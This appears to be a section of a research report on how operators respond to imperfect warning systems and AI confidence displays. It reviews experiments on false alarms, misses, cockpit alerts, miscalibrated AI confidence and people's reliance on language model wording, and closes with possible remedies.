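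Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is refraining from action as long as none appears. This report uses the term "reliance on silence" for the second response because it is narrower than reliance on a system in general. When a decision support system assesses its own model, compliance means setting its advice aside after a warning, and reliance on silence means following the advice without checking it when no warning appears.

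Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler write in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance with warnings should depend only on the share of warnings that are right, and reliance on silence only on the share of silences that are right. In the base-rate example, the monitor was right in 8 percent of its warnings and 99.99 percent of its silences. An operator should doubt its warnings and trust its silence, but experiments suggest that people find it hard to separate the two judgments. The aids in these experiments detected events such as a failed gauge or an approaching aircraft and did not check a situation model, but people faced the same choice between believing the aid and looking for themselves.

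### False alarms and misses compared

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. The value left the range in half of the 80 trials.

One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right in 60 percent of trials. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

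| Aid | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Because they kept watching the gauge, they accepted the aid's silence in only 5 percent of the failures it missed, but their steering suffered.

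False alarms did more damage. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect aid, and still agreed with 35 percent of the false ones. They were significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They also steered worse than the group with the perfect aid before any alarm had sounded, although their own aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on the aid's silence.

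The steering result has another possible explanation. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect an alarm almost every time and might have studied the gauge beforehand to be ready to check it. Dixon and colleagues point out that such preparation should have made responses faster, but they were slower. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded eye movements during simulated drone flights and again found that frequent false alarms drew attention toward the gauges and away from other tasks.

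Each of these aids made only one kind of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, after a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The researchers measured how willing the students were to report a target:

c = −½ [z(share of targets reported) + z(share of other images reported)]

A lower c means a person is more willing to report a target. Compared with trials without cues, compliance is how far c falls after a red cue, and reliance on silence is how far it rises after a green one. For example, a student who reports 70 percent of targets and 30 percent of other images without a cue has a c of 0. If a red cue raises these shares to 90 and 60 percent, c falls to −0.77 and compliance is 0.77.

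The students complied with red cues about equally whether 75 or 95 percent of green cues were right, as they should have. But when only 75 percent of red cues were right, they showed no reliance on green ones, although 90 percent of those were right. A common explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, doesn't fully account for this result, because every image came with a visible cue and the students learned after each trial whether their answer was right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target themselves, so any sign of unreliability makes them look harder.

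### Cockpit traffic alerts

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the opposite pattern in two experiments on cockpit alerts, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots did a steering task that resembled flying while monitoring a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them of any aircraft predicted to come within 3 miles.

The alert was right for 75 percent of aircraft in both experiments, but the designers set its threshold differently. For every 80 aircraft, it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second. With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots' sensitivity to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their steering error fell by about 11 percent. Steering probably improved because pilots who expected few misses could spend less time watching the traffic. Pilots in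 the second experiment took about a second longer to respond when steering was easy, but not when it was hard.

The two studies are compatible if the effect of a warning depends on how often it is right. About 70 percent of the alerts were right in the second cockpit experiment, compared with 56 percent of the alarms from the aid that did so much harm to the students. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, where fewer than half of all alerts may be right. They also say the size of the improvement in detection is partly unexplained. That improvement comes from comparing two groups of pilots, and neither experiment included pilots without an alert.

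Evidence from air traffic control also counts against the claim that false alarms always do more harm. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. They had often acted before the alert sounded. Their own view of the radar probably protected them from the alert's errors, although five facilities is a small sample for detecting a trend.

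False alarms can cause problems even when nobody misses a conflict. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) reviewed 313 conflict alerts and classified almost all of them as false, partly because position data from different sensors did not match. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73 percent reported a higher workload and 38 percent a poorer grasp of the situation. These are the controllers' own impressions, not measurements of their performance.

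Misses can also be the more damaging error. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses were enough to make operators rely much less on the absence of a warning, while the share of correct warnings had to fall much further before operators complied with them less. A designer therefore has to choose the warning threshold for each system, based on how often warnings will be right, how long it takes to check one, and whether operators can detect a missed failure by themselves.

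### Confidence that is too high or too low

Some systems report their confidence as a percentage instead of giving a warning, and that percentage can also be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants saw a photograph and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with its confidence and made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

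In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks without learning whether their answers were right. In the second, the researchers told them before practice whether the AI's confidence was too low, correct or too high. They also gave feedback after every practice task, and told participants the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. The table shows results without and with this support:

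| Average stated confidence | Noticed that it was wrong | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain over first answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% / 76% | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | – | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% / 74% | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 |

Without support, most people took the percentages at face value. A 10-point error in either direction removed about 40 percent of the benefit of the AI's advice, although the advice itself was just as good.

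With support, most people recognized the error, but their decisions improved very little. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often and rejected correct advice more often, and the two effects roughly canceled out. They also rated the AI's accuracy as less trustworthy than participants in the first experiment did, although the AI was still 70 percent accurate. They had good reason to distrust its stated confidence, but they came to distrust its answers as well.

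The wording of the disclosure may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that states 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Telling participants to subtract 10 points from each percentage would have been more useful, but none of them were told this.

Even the people who saw the wrong percentages improved on their first answers. This shows that the advice helped, but not that the percentages did. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice without a confidence percentage, so it is unclear whether a wrong percentage is worse than none.

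### How people read a language model's confidence

Language models often express confidence in words such as "I think" or "definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often people relied on answers worded this way. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 speakers who also spoke English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

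The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong when it used strong wording on multiple-choice questions. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
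| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The product assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That was true by design in the experiment, because participants never saw the answer, but in practice some people would recognize a wrong one. Newer models will also have different error rates, but the findings about readers are likely to last longer. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same people gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese, so the extra hedging doesn't necessarily make its answers safer. Designers therefore can't assume that a translated "I think" will have the same effect.

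Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plainly worded answers, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones. Readers seem to assume that an answer is confident if it expresses no doubt, but a language model may leave out its doubt simply because nobody asked for it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, users' confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy doesn't help when the model's internal confidence is high for a wrong answer, as it can be when a maintenance log is out of date.

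Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more realistically. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that lowered the average stated confidence of a small model, Llama-3-8B, from 87 to 40 percent. The gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 52 to about 5 percentage points. These figures imply that its accuracy stayed at around 35 percent, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the model stated lower confidence.

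However, better percentages may not be enough. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. This warning is not an experimental result, but it fits the photograph experiment, in which people rarely questioned the percentage they saw. The paper also notes that a company's update to its model can change the calibration, so a percentage may no longer mean what it did when developers tested it.

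### Adjusting trust after errors

Operators who notice an error can adjust. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies to learn how people change their reliance on an AI when its performance varies or its advice conflicts with other information, such as when a patient gets different recommendations from an AI and a doctor.

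The six studies provide little direct evidence. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. People's trust ratings fell after the errors, but their reliance fell less. In another study, higher stakes lowered stated trust in an AI compared with a human adviser, but affected reliance less. Few studies set up an explicit disagreement between the AI and another source, and none formally measured how well people's reliance matched the system's performance over time.

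Fike and colleagues conclude that a drop in reported trust doesn't reliably lead to an equal drop in reliance. The comparison is difficult because a questionnaire and a count of accepted recommendations have different scales. Continuing to follow an AI that has made errors can also be sensible if it is still more accurate than the person. But the finding matters for organizations that use questionnaires to check whether staff have learned from a failure, because staff may report less trust and still accept the same advice.

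The review recommends showing uncertainty, prompting people when sources disagree, and asking them to reflect after an error. It presents these as ideas to compare in future experiments.

### Whether a fallible check is better than none

A common argument for self-assessment is that even an imperfect monitor detects some failures, so it must be better than nothing. This would be true if operators behaved the same way with and without the monitor. If they change their behavior, the share of failures in which they follow bad advice is

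B = d(1 − k) + (1 − d)(1 − s)

Here d is the share of failures the monitor detects, k is the share of correct warnings the operator acts on, and s is the share of missed failures the operator notices unaided. Suppose operators without a monitor notice 60 percent of failures by themselves:

| Monitor and operator | d | k | s | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 60% | 40% |
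| Weak monitor, operator stays alert | 50% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Weak monitor, operator stops checking | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Strong monitor, operator stops checking | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Strong monitor, operator ignores half the warnings and stops checking | 90% | 50% | 0% | 55% |

The weak monitor halves the number of errors if operators keep checking, but increases it if they stop. A strong monitor can replace operators' own checks if they act on its warnings. The calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms, which can outweigh a small reduction in errors.

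The experiments support the idea that an aid can do harm, since students whose aid gave only false alarms did worse than students with no aid. In the digit search, when 90 percent of one color of cue and 95 percent of the other were right, sensitivity rose from 1.18 without cues to 2.39 with them in the second half of the experiment. When one color was right only 75 percent of the time, the cues made almost no difference (1.41 without them and 1.46 with them). Even with the better cues, the students would have done better by ignoring the images and following the cue, which would have given a sensitivity of 3.03.

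Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75 percent, even though they would do better without it. That figure comes from simple detection tasks, so it isn't a standard for other monitors.

### When silence becomes an endorsement

A monitor's silence is evidence only against failures that would have triggered a warning. In the base-rate example, silence lowers the probability that the model is invalid from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of failure, silence doesn't change the probability of that failure. A green light labeled "model valid" looks the same in both cases, so it reassures the operator even about failures the monitor can't detect.

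An alarm's silence can also stop being informative during use, as happened with the 200-meter alarm on the Royal Majesty when the antenna cable failed. This danger is probably greatest where people approve advice routinely, as they may in military command, because nothing prompts them to ask what the monitor has tested. A display can reduce the problem by showing the last test and its result, such as "GPS agrees with Loran-C", and by showing "not tested" when the second source is missing.

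### Remedies

Warning people about a monitor's errors is the easiest remedy, but the results so far are disappointing. Students in the gauge experiment knew their aid would give false alarms, but it still impaired their performance. In the photograph experiment, disclosure and practice with feedback helped people recognize the AI's overconfidence but didn't make their final answers much more accurate. That experiment combined several kinds of help, so it can't show whether practice with failures would work better by itself or over a longer period.

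There is better support for letting operators check the system against an independent source. The students whose aid missed most failures caught nearly all of them by watching the gauge, and the air traffic controllers often acted on their own view of the radar before an alert. But watching the gauge took attention away from steering. An operator with several urgent tasks may not be able to keep checking, so that source has to be quick to read, or the system has to do the comparison itself.

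The form of the warning also matters. In the first cockpit experiment, pilots detected conflicts much better with a spoken alert than with a colored border (sensitivity of 2.14 versus 1.37). In the second, where alerts were more frequent, the difference almost disappeared and the spoken alerts may have slightly disrupted steering.

Graded warnings are supposed to help operators decide how urgently to respond. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with an additional middle level for aircraft close to the 3-mile limit, signaled by an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic". The graded alert did not improve detection in either experiment. In the first, steering error was about 7 percent higher than with the simple alert. In the second, pilots responded more slowly to the graded visual alert when steering was hard.

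Graded alerts did better in two other studies cited by Wickens and Colcombe. In one from 1988, the alerts helped people with the monitored task when their other task was difficult, and in one from 2002, they made a visual search more accurate when there was no other task. The middle level in the cockpit experiments may have been a poor test. About half of the aircraft that triggered it were real conflicts, roughly the same share as among all aircraft, so it gave pilots almost no help in deciding whether to act. A graded warning about a situation model might work better if each level called for a different action, such as comparing two receivers at the lower level and setting the advice aside at the higher one.
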